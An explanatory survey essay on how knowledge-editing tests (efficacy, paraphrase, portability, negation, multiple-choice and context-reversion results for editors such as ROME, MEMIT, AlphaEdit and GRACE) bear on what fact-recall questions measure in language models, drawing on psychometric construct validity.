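# Ripple-effect and portability tests in knowledge editing as evidence about what fact-recall questions measure

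## What is knowledge editing, and how can it test what a question measures?

Knowledge editing techniques change one fact in a language model and aim to leave the rest of the model as it was. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next (strictly, to each token, which can be a word or part of one). It learns facts about the world from training on large amounts of text. Some of these are wrong, and others go out of date when a footballer changes clubs or a country elects a new president. Retraining the whole model to correct one fact is expensive, and editing is cheaper.

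To check whether an edit has worked, researchers ask the edited model questions. Some repeat the corrected fact, while others reword it, ask about something that follows from it, or ask about unrelated facts. Researchers designed these tests to compare editing methods, but the results also bear on what a factual question measures when put to a language model. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", that alone is weak evidence that it believes Paris is the capital. The model may have a state that also guides its answers about where the French parliament sits, or it may only have learned to follow those five words with "Paris". Editing can help distinguish these possibilities, because researchers deliberately change one answer and then see which others change with it.

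### Facts, edits and recall items

Knowledge-editing researchers write a fact as a triplet (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, for example (France, capital, Paris). An edit deliberately changes a model so that it gives a new object for one subject and relation, turning (s, r, o) into (s, r, o*). Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, distinguish modifications from injections. A modification replaces an object the model already has for the subject and relation, while an injection adds a fact the model lacks. If the relation allows several objects, as "sibling" does, the injected object joins the ones already there. Most of what follows concerns modifications, because the old answer can reappear after the edit.

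Many benchmark edits are deliberately false. For two of the three groups of facts in their benchmark, Cohen and colleagues draw the new object at random from the objects of the same relation, so the new capital of France would be another city, such as London. An older collection, CounterFact, consists of unlikely changes such as moving the Louvre from Paris to Rome. False edits are useful because a model is very unlikely to have learned them from its training text. If an edited model puts the Louvre in Rome, the answer very probably comes from the edit.

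A recall item is a single question or sentence to complete that asks directly for one fact. Cohen and colleagues note that researchers typically decide whether a model has a fact by checking whether it predicts the object when a prompt gives the subject and the relation. Researchers then use the same sort of prompt both as the target of the edit and to check whether the edit worked. A study that used only this check would show only that the editing method can produce the intended answer.

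Cohen and colleagues treat a model's knowledge as a graph of triplets and define the ripple effect of an edit as the set of triplets that the model must add, change or delete to match the new state of the world. They call the size of this set the edit's severity. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France would also change the country of the Colosseum and the language of the city's inhabitants, while one that gives the musician Prince another sibling would change far less.

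### Three ways to make an edit

Locate-and-edit methods, among them ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, overwrite a small part of the model's weights, the numbers that training has set. As a model processes a sentence, it keeps a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token, and successive layers transform these vectors. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, give the common recipe with the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is". Researchers first look for the token and the layer at which a change to the vector does most to change the answer. The token is often the last one in the subject's name, here "Darrieux". Call the vector that enters the chosen weight matrix $k$, and the matrix $W$. The matrix puts out $Wk$, and the model goes on to answer "French". By gradient descent, a method of stepwise improvement, the editor then finds a vector $m$ which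 would make the model answer "English" if it came out of the matrix instead. What remains is to compute a change $\Delta$ to the matrix:

$$\Delta^* = \arg\min_{\Delta}\ \sum_{i}\|(W+\Delta)k_i - m_i\| \;+\; \lambda\sum_{j}\|(W+\Delta)k_j - m_j\|$$

The first sum runs over the facts to edit and pulls the output for each subject towards its target. The second runs over a sample of other text, where the targets represent the model's existing behaviour, and $\lambda$ sets the importance of preserving that behaviour. The new weights map the internal representation of the subject to one that yields the new object.

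In in-context editing, the researcher writes the new fact into the prompt ("Imagine that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome"), followed by the question, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The edit works through attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that standard models keep no memory from one run to the next, so the edit lasts only as long as the sentence stays in the prompt. A correct answer about a consequence then shows that the model can reason from a sentence in its prompt, but not whether it would do the same with a fact in its weights.

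Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) uses ordinary training. A researcher generates many documents that treat the new fact as true, such as travel guides and news items that mention the Eiffel Tower as a sight in Rome, and trains the model further on them. The model predicts the next word of each passage, and training adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual word more probable. The researcher doesn't choose which weights change. The documents can also spell out consequences of the new fact. If a travel guide gives directions to the tower by the Rome metro, a later question about the metro tests memory of that guide as much as inference.

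### How researchers score an edit

The standard scores are averages over a set of $N$ edits. The model is $f$ before editing and $f_i$ after edit $i$. For that edit, $x_i$ is the edited prompt and $o_i^*$ is the new object. The expression $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Efficacy, which many papers call reliability or edit success, is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt itself:

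$$\text{efficacy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x_i)=o_i^*]$$

The paraphrase score (generalization or generality in many papers) replaces the edited prompt with a set $P_i$ of rewordings that call for the same answer:

$$\text{paraphrase score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|P_i|}\sum_{x\in P_i}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)=o_i^*]$$

Portability uses a set $D_i$ of questions that depend on the edited fact without restating it. Each question $q$ comes with its own answer $a$, the one that would be right if the edit were true:

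$$\text{portability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|D_i|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D_i}\mathbf{1}[f_i(q)=a]$$

Specificity, or locality, uses a set $U_i$ of prompts that the edit should not touch, and compares the edited model with the old one:

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|U_i|}\sum_{x\in U_i}\mathbf{1}[f_i(x)=f(x)]$$

Under this formula, a model gets full marks if it was wrong about the Louvre before the edit and gives the same wrong answer afterward. Some evaluations instead compare the model's answer with the correct one.

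The equals sign can also be defined in more than one way. Suppose that after an edit the model gives "Rome" a probability of 0.20, "Paris" 0.15 and the word "the" 0.30. The edit fails if "Rome" must be the model's top completion, but succeeds if "Rome" only has to be more probable than the old object, "Paris". Researchers use both rules, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which one produced it.

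### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1950s. They had tests for traits such as anxiety or honesty, but couldn't observe the traits directly to check the tests. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, called such a trait a construct, meaning an attribute that the investigator postulates and assumes is reflected in test performance. Their example is a test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. The correlation suggests that the test measures proneness to anxiety, but it could also mean that the test measures academic ambition. The ambition explanation becomes less likely if scores also correlate with fraternity brothers' ratings of a student's tenseness (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but have almost no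 relation to social class or career aims.

The figures count as evidence only because a theory links anxiety to sweating and tenseness and not to social class. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, meaning a system of laws that ties constructs to one another and to things we can observe. They hold that saying what anxiety is means stating the laws in which it occurs. So if a prediction fails, the test may not measure the construct, the network may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction poorly.

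They regard a retest after an experimental intervention as stronger evidence than a retest after whatever happened in between, and they discuss coaching as an example. If coaching improves both a pupil's test score and the pupil's intellectual work in school, the higher score is evidence in favor of the test. If coaching raises only the score, the test is a poor measure of intellect. An edit that changes the recall answer but none of the answers that depend on it resembles the second kind of coaching.

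Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. Every test, they argue, is a trait-method unit: the score reflects the trait and also the manner of measuring it. Different measures of one trait should agree, which is convergent validity. Measures of different traits should not move together more than the traits themselves do, which is discriminant validity. To separate trait from method, an investigator needs at least two of each, and sets out all the correlations in a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Among their examples are data that Kelley and Krey collected in 1934 on schoolchildren, with ratings by classmates as one method and a word-association test as the other. Two of the traits give this excerpt, with the reliability of each measure in parentheses:

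| | Courtesy, classmates | Honesty, classmates | Courtesy, word test | Honesty, word test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, classmates | (0.82) | | | |
| Honesty, classmates | 0.74 | (0.80) | | |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 | (0.28) | |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.27 | (0.38) |

The two measures of honesty correlate at 0.12, although they supposedly measure the same thing. Classmates' ratings of honesty and courtesy correlate at 0.74, so these ratings mostly reflect a general impression of the child.

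Campbell and Fiske check a matrix against four conditions. Correlations between different measures of the same trait should be clearly above zero. They should also be higher than correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, and higher than correlations between different traits measured by the same method. Finally, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever method is used. Campbell and Fiske found that the published matrices seldom met all four conditions.

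They make two further points that also apply to language models. The first is that reliability is agreement between very similar methods and validity is agreement between very different ones, with a continuum in between. The second is that when two measures of a trait disagree, one possible explanation is that the trait is not a functional unity, meaning that the responses are specific to each test and no single thing underlies them. For a model, that would mean it has no single "view of where the Eiffel Tower stands", only separate tendencies to answer separate prompts.

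### Facts as traits, ways of asking as methods

In an editing experiment, facts correspond to traits, and ways of asking correspond to methods. The Eiffel Tower's city is one trait, which a researcher can measure with a sentence to complete, a reworded question, a true-or-false statement or a question in French. The Louvre's city is another trait, which the same methods can measure. After an edit that changes the tower's city, convergent validity requires all the measures of that city to change together. Discriminant validity requires the measures of the Louvre's city to stay the same, including the one that uses the same sentence pattern as the edited prompt.

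On this mapping, the paraphrase score is near the reliability end of Campbell and Fiske's continuum when the rewordings are slight. For example, "The Eiffel Tower is located in" and "The Eiffel Tower can be found in" are hardly different methods. A question in another language, or one whose correct answer is "false", is a harder test of agreement.

Consequences fit less well because the country of the Eiffel Tower is a different triplet from its city, so strictly speaking a question about the country measures another trait. A law of the kind Cronbach and Meehl had in mind connects the two triplets: a building is in the country its city belongs to. Portability therefore tests part of the network around the fact. When a consequence fails to change, the recall item may be at fault, or the model may lack the connecting fact (that Rome is in Italy) or be unable to combine the two facts.

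The statistics also differ. Campbell and Fiske's coefficients describe how scores vary together across many people, whereas an editing study usually reports averages over many edits to a handful of models. Suppose efficacy is 1.0 and portability is 0.5. These averages could mean that half of the edits produced all their consequences or that every edit produced half of them. Correlating the two scores across edits would not help, because a recall score that never varies cannot correlate with anything. (Campbell and Fiske warn that a restricted range of scores depresses correlations.) Editing studies rely on intervention instead of correlation, so the researcher knows what changed and when, which a psychologist using a questionnaire rarely does.

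Language models show method effects. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, gave three models a fifty-item personality questionnaire and found that they tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, such as being extraverted and being introverted. On the measure they used, full agreement with every item would score 4, and about a million human respondents averaged close to zero. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5. GPT-4 scored 0.6, a difference from the human sample that was not statistically significant. These models are old and the numbers may not hold for current ones, but the reasoning does not depend on the numbers. If an item and its opposite draw the same answer, neither answer is much evidence about the trait, and a researcher who used only one of the two items would not notice.

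*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) compares three competing theories of validity for language models. On Cronbach and Meehl's account, a construct gets its meaning from its place in the nomological network. On Messick and Kane's inferential account, validity depends on whether the evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. Borsboom's causal account requires that the attribute exists and that variation in it causes variation in the scores. Freiesleben prefers the network account, chiefly because it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality as an inner attribute. That seems right for such broad capabilities. But a single fact is narrower, and he grants that research on model internals has found mechanisms for narrow items, including concrete places such as Paris.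 Editing is also a causal procedure. So we can use the network to work out which answers should change, and still ask what caused them to change.

### What counts as a belief

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) distinguishes beliefs from subdoxastic states, which carry information and help to bring beliefs about but are not beliefs themselves. For example, suppose a speaker's language faculty stores a grammatical rule that the speaker is unaware of, and the speaker believes that if this rule holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. The speaker will not conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, because the stored rule does not combine with the belief. A linguist who explicitly believed the rule would draw the conclusion at once. Stich calls beliefs "inferentially promiscuous" because, given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help lead to almost any other, whereas a subdoxastic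 state feeds into a narrow range of results.

Stich's second mark of belief is that people can normally become conscious of what they believe. Editing tests have no bearing on that, so the definition used from here on leaves it out. A belief is a state of the model that produces the recall answer and also shapes the answers to questions that depend on the fact. As Stich notes, people do not draw every inference open to them, so missing some consequences does not show that a model lacks the belief.

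For language models in particular, Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal representation should meet before anyone calls it belief-like:

- accuracy: it should be mostly right on matters where one would expect the model to be right
- coherence: it should respect logic, and stay the same when a sentence changes its wording but not its meaning
- uniformity: it should work the same way across subject areas
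- use: the model should draw on it in producing its output.

Each is a matter of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein give an example of what happens when a researcher relies on accuracy alone. Others had trained probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal state, to distinguish true sentences from false ones. These probes were right more than 80% of the time on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not".

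Editing tests can readily check coherence and use. Rewording, negation and translation test coherence, and questions about consequences test whether the model uses the fact. Accuracy has to be tested on the unedited baseline, where the same tests are run on facts the model learned in ordinary training, because benchmark edits are so often false by design. The two authors also hesitate to require that a model's beliefs stay consistent when its weights change, but an editing study doesn't need that requirement to test coherence. If an edited model's answers place the Eiffel Tower in Rome and, immediately afterwards, in France, they are incoherent regardless of what it answered before the edit.

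A larger reservation is that Herrmann and Levinstein wrote their standards for representations inside the model and doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs from behaviour alone, which is all the editing scores measure. When the recall answer and its consequences change together, a single shared state is the simplest explanation, but this is still an inference. The inference is weaker for SDF, where the training documents may have taught the model each consequence separately, than for a small change to one weight matrix aimed at one prompt.

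### One edit, four possible results

If an edit to move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome works, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Rome". At least four different changes in the model could produce that completion. The table shows the answers each change would produce on five further tests.

| What the edit changed | Rewording: "Which city would you visit to climb the Eiffel Tower?" | Negation: "The Eiffel Tower is not in the city of" | Consequence: "In which country is the Eiffel Tower?" | Other language: "Dans quelle ville se trouve la tour Eiffel ?" | Unrelated fact: "The Louvre is in the city of" |
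|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A belief | Rome | Any city except Rome | Italy | Rome | Paris |
| A response tied to one wording | Paris | Same as before the edit | France | Paris | Paris |
| A bare association between the tower and Rome | Rome | Rome | Uncertain: Rome, France or Italy | Rome if both names lead to the same internal representation, otherwise Paris | Paris |
| Much of the model at once | Rome, or a stray answer | Rome, or a stray answer | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Often no longer Paris |

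Efficacy is perfect in every row, so it can't be used to distinguish them. A good paraphrase score rules out a response tied to one wording, but not a bare association. The negation test is needed to distinguish that association from a belief, and only the unrelated fact shows damage to the rest of the model. The Colosseum would not work as the unrelated fact, because a model that now answers "Rome" to everything would get it right.

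Existing evidence on negation favours the third row. Liu and colleagues tested nine recent locate-and-edit methods on four data sets and report that all of them collapsed. After an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue to English, the model also completes "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English", even when the researchers make the edit with the negated sentence. The recipe for these methods suggests why. Information in such a model flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, and "not" comes after the name, so the vector $k$ at "Darrieux" is the same with or without "not". The new weights push it towards $m$ in both cases. Only later parts of the model can make "not" change the answer, and the formula does not require the edit to preserve that effect.

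A model with only an association might still answer the question in the consequence column correctly, because "Italy" often appears near "Rome" in text. A better question has an answer that isn't closely associated with "Rome". Asked whether the Eiffel Tower is north or south of Milan, a model with the belief should switch from north to south, though a guess will be right half the time. Another way to detect an association is to ask for a city that is connected to the tower but shouldn't change with the edit. Gustave Eiffel was born in Dijon, so a model that now gives Rome as the birthplace of the man the Eiffel Tower is named after is wrongly applying the new object to a different question.

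These patterns are hard to interpret without results from the unedited model. If the unedited model completes "The Colosseum is not in the city of" with "Rome", it handles "not" badly for facts it learned in ordinary training, so the same error after an edit is not evidence against the edit in particular. The error might still count against the recall question, because answering that question correctly would not predict a correct answer to a closely related one, even in an unedited model.

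## Does an edited fact survive a change in how it is asked?

The narrowest test of convergence keeps the fact the same and changes only the wording of the question or the format of the answer. In early results, edits appeared to pass almost perfectly, at least when the question was reworded.

### Near-perfect scores on zsRE and CounterFact

Most of those results come from two collections. zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) pairs short-answer questions with reworded versions; one question asks which fictional universe Superman belongs to. CounterFact, whose edits are deliberately false, gives the model sentences to complete. ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023) became known for near-perfect efficacy on such tests.

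Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, tested these editors again with the usual scoring method and then with one closer to ordinary use. In the second method, an instruction comes before the question, the model writes its answer unaided until it stops on its own, and another language model grades the answer. The table shows their results in percent for Llama-3-8B, a small open model from 2024, with each edit made on a fresh copy of the model.

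| Editor and data set | Efficacy, usual scoring | Efficacy, realistic | Paraphrase score, usual scoring | Paraphrase score, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, zsRE | 99.6 | 82.0 | 97.1 | 78.9 |
| MEMIT, zsRE | 98.2 | 80.3 | 96.1 | 78.1 |
| GRACE, zsRE | 99.9 | 3.6 | 26.1 | 3.2 |
| ROME, CounterFact | 99.9 | 87.7 | 42.2 | 49.1 |
| MEMIT, CounterFact | 99.8 | 88.2 | 51.6 | 55.7 |

On zsRE, realistic scoring lowers ROME's and MEMIT's scores by about 18 points, with similar drops for the original question and its rewording. Changing a few words in the question therefore does little harm to these edits.

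The CounterFact paraphrase scores are much lower, even under the usual scoring, which here means the share of answer tokens that match. Scores are higher under the looser rule, which requires only that the new object be more probable than the old one. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) used that rule and reports paraphrase scores between 94% and 100% for ROME and MEMIT on CounterFact edits. Its tests used a selected set of cases and the chat version of the same model, but the rule probably explains much of the gap.

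Unlike the other two, GRACE leaves the weights alone and keeps its edits in a separate store, which it uses when a question resembles an edited one. Its efficacy is almost perfect, but it fails on most rewordings. On another data set, its efficacy fell from 99.8% to 41.2% when Yang and colleagues merely put a task instruction before the edited question.

### What teacher forcing adds to a score

A language model normally writes its answer one token at a time, predicting each one from the question and the tokens it has already written. Under teacher forcing, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) describes it, the researcher appends the correct answer to the question and runs the model once. The model predicts each token of the answer from the question and the correct tokens before it, even if it would have written different ones.

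An unedited Llama model answers "Aubert" when asked who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The correct answer is John Russell Hind. If the model still began with "Aubert" after an edit, it would get the question wrong in ordinary generation. Under teacher forcing, however, the researcher supplies the correct preceding words, so the model only has to predict "Russell" after "John" and "Hind" after "John Russell". If it did both, a score that counts matching tokens would give it about 67%, for two words out of three, even though it would never have produced the answer itself.

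The asteroid example comes from *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which measured the effect on 1,000 zsRE facts with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. AlphaEdit's efficacy was 96.16% with teacher forcing and 78.00% without it, compared with 45.74% and 18.10% for the unedited model. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the efficacy of another editor, UltraEdit, fell from 74% to 23%.

Teacher forcing may not explain all of these gaps, because the scores with teacher forcing apparently also include partial credit. If each of 1,000 questions is marked either right or wrong, the total must be a multiple of 0.1%. The Llama scores without teacher forcing are all multiples of 0.1%, but the scores of 96.16% and 45.74% with teacher forcing are not.

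Yang and colleagues isolated the effects of individual evaluation choices on 3,000 questions from QAEdit, a benchmark they built from three ordinary question-answering datasets. Removing only teacher forcing lowered ROME's efficacy on Llama-3-8B from 98.5% to 96.7% and MEMIT's from 96.5% to 92.9%. When an instruction preceded the question, removing teacher forcing lowered efficacy more, from 93.0% to 85.1% for ROME and from 90.7% to 78.6% for MEMIT.

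The usual practice of cutting off the model's output at the length of the correct answer had a much larger effect. When the researchers let the model stop by itself, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8% and MEMIT's from 88.6% to 46.1%. With an instruction before the question, the scores fell less, to 55.6% and 52.9%. One edited model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics and then kept repeating his name. Another, asked about the end of April Fools' Day, began with the target answer, "April 1st", but continued "ends at noon on April 2nd".

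These two failures have different implications for what the model believes. The second model contradicted its own answer, while the first gave the right answer but didn't stop. Gu and colleagues, following Yang's group, still instructed their judge model to count a repeated correct answer as wrong. Realistic scores therefore understate how often the model has the new fact, while the usual scores overstate it. Yang and colleagues' headline figures, 38.5% against about 96%, are also averages over six editors, and GRACE's score of 1.2% lowers the first. On the same questions, with Llama-2-7B, ROME reached 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

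### What the model could answer before the edit

A score after editing is hard to interpret when the unedited model already scores 45.74%. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, found the same problem on three common data sets. Before any edit, Llama-2-7B correctly answered 37.5% of the zsRE questions, 47.4% of those on recent facts from Wikidata and 61.4% of those on biographical facts. After editing with ROME, it scored between 95% and 98% on all three. Only the gain is evidence about the edit, and for the biographical facts it is about 35 points. This problem hardly arises when the edits insert false facts, but it affects every data set that consists of corrections.

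The benchmark HalluEditBench addresses this by using only questions that the model gets wrong, so efficacy before editing is zero by construction. Its questions are based on Wikidata facts and cover 26 topics. It uses about 2,000 questions for each of three models, sampled from more than 12,000 that the model answered incorrectly. One form of finetuning, FT-M, had scored close to 100% on the older data sets but corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on HalluEditBench.

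Huang and colleagues also asked the models about each fact in other formats, using rewordings, yes-or-no questions, multiple-choice questions and reversed questions. The unedited models had failed every direct question, yet they answered some of these correctly. Guessing could explain some of the correct yes-or-no and multiple-choice answers, but hardly any of the correct answers to rewordings that ask for a name. So a wrong answer to one recall question doesn't establish that a model lacks the fact, even if the fact was never edited.

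Editing often lowered scores on formats other than the direct question. GRACE was among the best methods on the direct question but lowered the score on every other format. Two kinds of finetuning lowered it on some formats, and only in-context editing improved it more than slightly. An editor can therefore correct a model's answer to the direct question while worsening its answers to other questions about the same fact. A study that reported only scores after editing would miss this.

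### Choosing between the old answer and the new one

Gu and colleagues' main test was multiple choice. They first asked the unedited model each question and had it write passages supporting its answer. They then asked again with those passages in the prompt, and kept the question only if the answer stayed the same, so the edits had to displace answers that the model gave consistently. After editing, the model saw the question with its old answer and the new one as options, and had to reply with a letter. In a second version, it could also choose "I am uncertain / not sure".

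The researchers call it "surface compliance" when a model writes the new answer unaided but does not pick it from the list. One would expect picking it to be easier than recalling it, because the list includes the new answer. They tested AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit. The last two turn a requested edit into a weight change without first tracing where the model stores the fact. All figures are percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

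| | Efficacy, teacher forcing | Efficacy, ordinary generation | Paraphrase score, ordinary generation | New answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7 | 18.1 | 16.3 | 33.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2 | 78.0 | 67.8 | 79.4 |
| RLEdit | 93.6 | 72.5 | 64.8 | 41.9 |
| UltraEdit | 89.9 | 58.5 | 49.2 | 37.3 |

AlphaEdit does as well on the choice as on recall. RLEdit is only a few points behind AlphaEdit on recall and rewordings, but on the choice, the model it edited picks the new answer only 8 points more often than the unedited model. If the columns cover the same 1,000 facts, at least 30.6% of RLEdit's edits (72.5 minus 41.9) produced the new answer in free writing but failed in the choice. That share is at least 21.2% for UltraEdit and between zero and 20.6% for AlphaEdit.

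Probabilities don't predict this. After an RLEdit edit, the new answer was on average about 3,500 times as probable as the old one when the model answered the question freely (a difference of 8.17 in natural logarithms), yet there was almost no change in the other format.

The paper's table does not state whether the "uncertain" option was available. Across three wordings of the prompt and both orders of the options, the unedited model chose the new answer 38% to 41% of the time without that option and 50% to 51% with it. Oddly, the extra option raised the share, and neither range includes the 33.7% in the main results. UltraEdit's gain of 3.6 points is much smaller than the change a different prompt can cause. Gu and colleagues also write that RLEdit and UltraEdit fell below the unedited model and drew many more "uncertain" replies, but the table shows them slightly above it. On either account,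 the two editors did little to change which answer the model picks.

The new answers in this experiment are true, so an unedited model may be able to select one that it could not produce. The researchers reduced this advantage by editing the same 1,000 facts again in the edited models, this time towards false answers. The models then chose the new answer 56.6% of the time with AlphaEdit, 8.4% with RLEdit and 8.0% with UltraEdit. The earlier edits may have interfered with the later ones, but the drop suggests that most of the correct choices after RLEdit and UltraEdit in the first round came from information the model already held before editing.

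### Negated sentences and true-or-false statements

The negation result for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue comes from a larger experiment by Liu and colleagues, who made every edit in two forms, with the new object following either "is" or "is not". They then queried the model in both forms and counted how often it produced the new object. The new object is the right answer only when the edit and the query have the same form. An edit stating that her mother tongue is not English, for example, gives the model no reason to answer that it is.

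Each model received 2,000 edits, in batches of 100. The table gives the range of scores, in percent, across nine locate-and-edit methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly.

| Data set | Edit "is", query "is" | Edit "is", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is not" | Edit "is not", query "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 96–98 | 67–77 | 96–98 | 76–86 |
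| zsRE | 94–96 | 83–89 | 94–96 | 82–92 |
| MQuAKE | 78–97 | 52–65 | 77–96 | 67–82 |
| WikiCounterfact | 65–78 | 4–8 | 59–74 | 34–56 |

Adding "not" makes surprisingly little difference on the first three data sets. On the fourth, WikiCounterfact, a model edited with "is" rarely gives the new object after "is not", so Liu and colleagues' claim that all nine methods collapse on all four data sets is too strong. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct also rarely gives the new object there, doing so in 2% to 15% of cases. Some of the problem remains, because under the looser rule the new object is still more probable than the old one after "is not" in 76% to 81% of the Llama cases.

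These errors are evidence against the edits only if unedited models handle "not" better, which they may not. People mostly write "X is not Y" to deny something a reader might assume, so a name closely linked to the subject is a natural continuation. The paper doesn't control for this, since it doesn't report how often the unedited model gives the original object after "is not".

The edits made with "is not" don't fill the gap either. If the model tends to disregard "not", an edit with "is not" amounts to an edit with "is", and the new object should appear after both phrasings. The researchers' explanation, that the edit ties the new object directly to the subject's name, predicts the same numbers. Neither explanation easily accounts for the results on WikiCounterfact, where an edited model of the same kind does respond to "not".

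In their other test, the model reads a statement such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" and answers "True" or "False" instead of producing the word itself. After a successful edit it should answer "True". With Llama, accuracy was 46% to 77% on CounterFact, 60% to 71% on zsRE, 46% to 66% on WikiCounterfact and 16% to 34% on MQuAKE, depending on the editing method. With Qwen, it was 27% to 37% on CounterFact and 46% to 55% on zsRE. On WikiCounterfact and MQuAKE it was 12% to 19%, except for one method that reached 74% on MQuAKE although its efficacy there was only 38%.

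The scoring method makes these figures look worse than they are. Liu and colleagues dropped every statement that the model called true both before and after the edit, but kept those it called true before and false after, which count as failures. If a model answered at random both times, the four possible pairs of answers would be equally likely. One pair is dropped and only one of the other three counts as a success, so the model would score 33%, not 50%. Llama is clearly above 33% on three data sets. Qwen is far below it on WikiCounterfact and MQuAKE, so it mostly continues to reject statements that it would complete with the edited answer.

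The test can also overstate an edit's success because it never presents the old fact, which the model should now reject. An edit that made the model answer "True" to everything would get full marks.

### Mentioning the old answer

The prompts so far had no surrounding text. Xie and colleagues added text that contains the old answer. Suppose an edit changes a model's answer for who is president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. They inserted a short Wikipedia summary about Biden, his name repeated several times, or the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" before the sentence the model had to complete. They call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to the plain prompt but returns to the old one when such text is added.

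They used two measures. OM is the share of prompts on which the model actually outputs the old answer, and OP is the share on which the old answer is more probable than the new one. With $a$ for the inserted text and $x$ for the original prompt:

$$\text{OM} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[f'(a \oplus x) = o]\big], \qquad \text{OP} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}[P(o \mid a \oplus x) > P(o^* \mid a \oplus x)]\big]$$

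Here $f'$ is the edited model and $\oplus$ joins two pieces of text. The table gives OM in percent for CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Efficacy on the plain prompts was 100% throughout.

| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Repeated name | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

OP was at most four points higher than OM in these cases, but the gap can be much larger. For AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, with zsRE facts and a repeated name, OM was 28% and OP was 66%. The old answer was more probable than the new one in most cases, but the model often wrote something else.

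These percentages don't estimate how often edits revert in general, because Xie and colleagues kept only cases where the inserted text had already caused an edit by ROME, MEMIT or the older editor MEND to revert. The rates do show that, in these cases, the weakness carries over between editors and models.

Interpreting even an unselected rate requires knowing how easily the same kind of text overrides a fact that the model learned in training. The multiple-choice experiment offers a rough comparison. When Gu and colleagues added a passage supporting the old answer, the share choosing the new answer after AlphaEdit fell from 79.4% to 5.9%. This drop may not mean that the edit was especially fragile, because the unedited model also followed added text over its weights. A passage supporting the correct answer raised its share of correct answers from 33.7% to 88.5%, even though the researchers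 had selected its original answers for their firmness.

It is sometimes reasonable for an edited model to follow the text in its prompt instead of the edit. A Wikipedia summary of Biden may well state that he was president, and the model has to produce an answer from conflicting information. A question or a bare name asserts nothing, so going back to the original fact is harder to justify there. Huang and colleagues tested open contradiction by telling edited models up to ten times that their answer was wrong. Facts supplied in the prompt held up worse than the other kinds of edit.

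Xie and colleagues traced the reversions to attention heads in the later layers. When they switched off the heads that most favoured the old answer in Llama edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57% to 36%, and the new answer's rose from 16% to 21%. They conclude that the heads hold the original knowledge. But the old answer was in the prompt, and the heads might copy it from there. Inserting a question about a third person, such as "Is Barack Obama the President of the U.S.?", would help to decide between these explanations. The model should then answer "Obama" if the heads copy from the prompt and "Biden" if they hold the original knowledge. Xie and colleagues did not include such a question among their three kinds of insertion. A smaller experiment on unlearning, in which training suppresses a fact, gives their view some support. An automatically generated string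 of text brought the fact back, and late heads again promoted it.

### Which explanations remain

In the table of predicted patterns, the easiest row to exclude is the response tied to one wording. Most successful zsRE edits made with ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit still work when the question is reworded, so that row does not describe these methods, although it does describe GRACE well.

Edits made with RLEdit and UltraEdit survive rewording but mostly disappear when the model has to answer a multiple-choice question by choosing a letter. This pattern does not match any row in the table. Whether the model gives the new answer depends on the answer format. This is a method effect, and rewordings that all ask for free text cannot reveal it.

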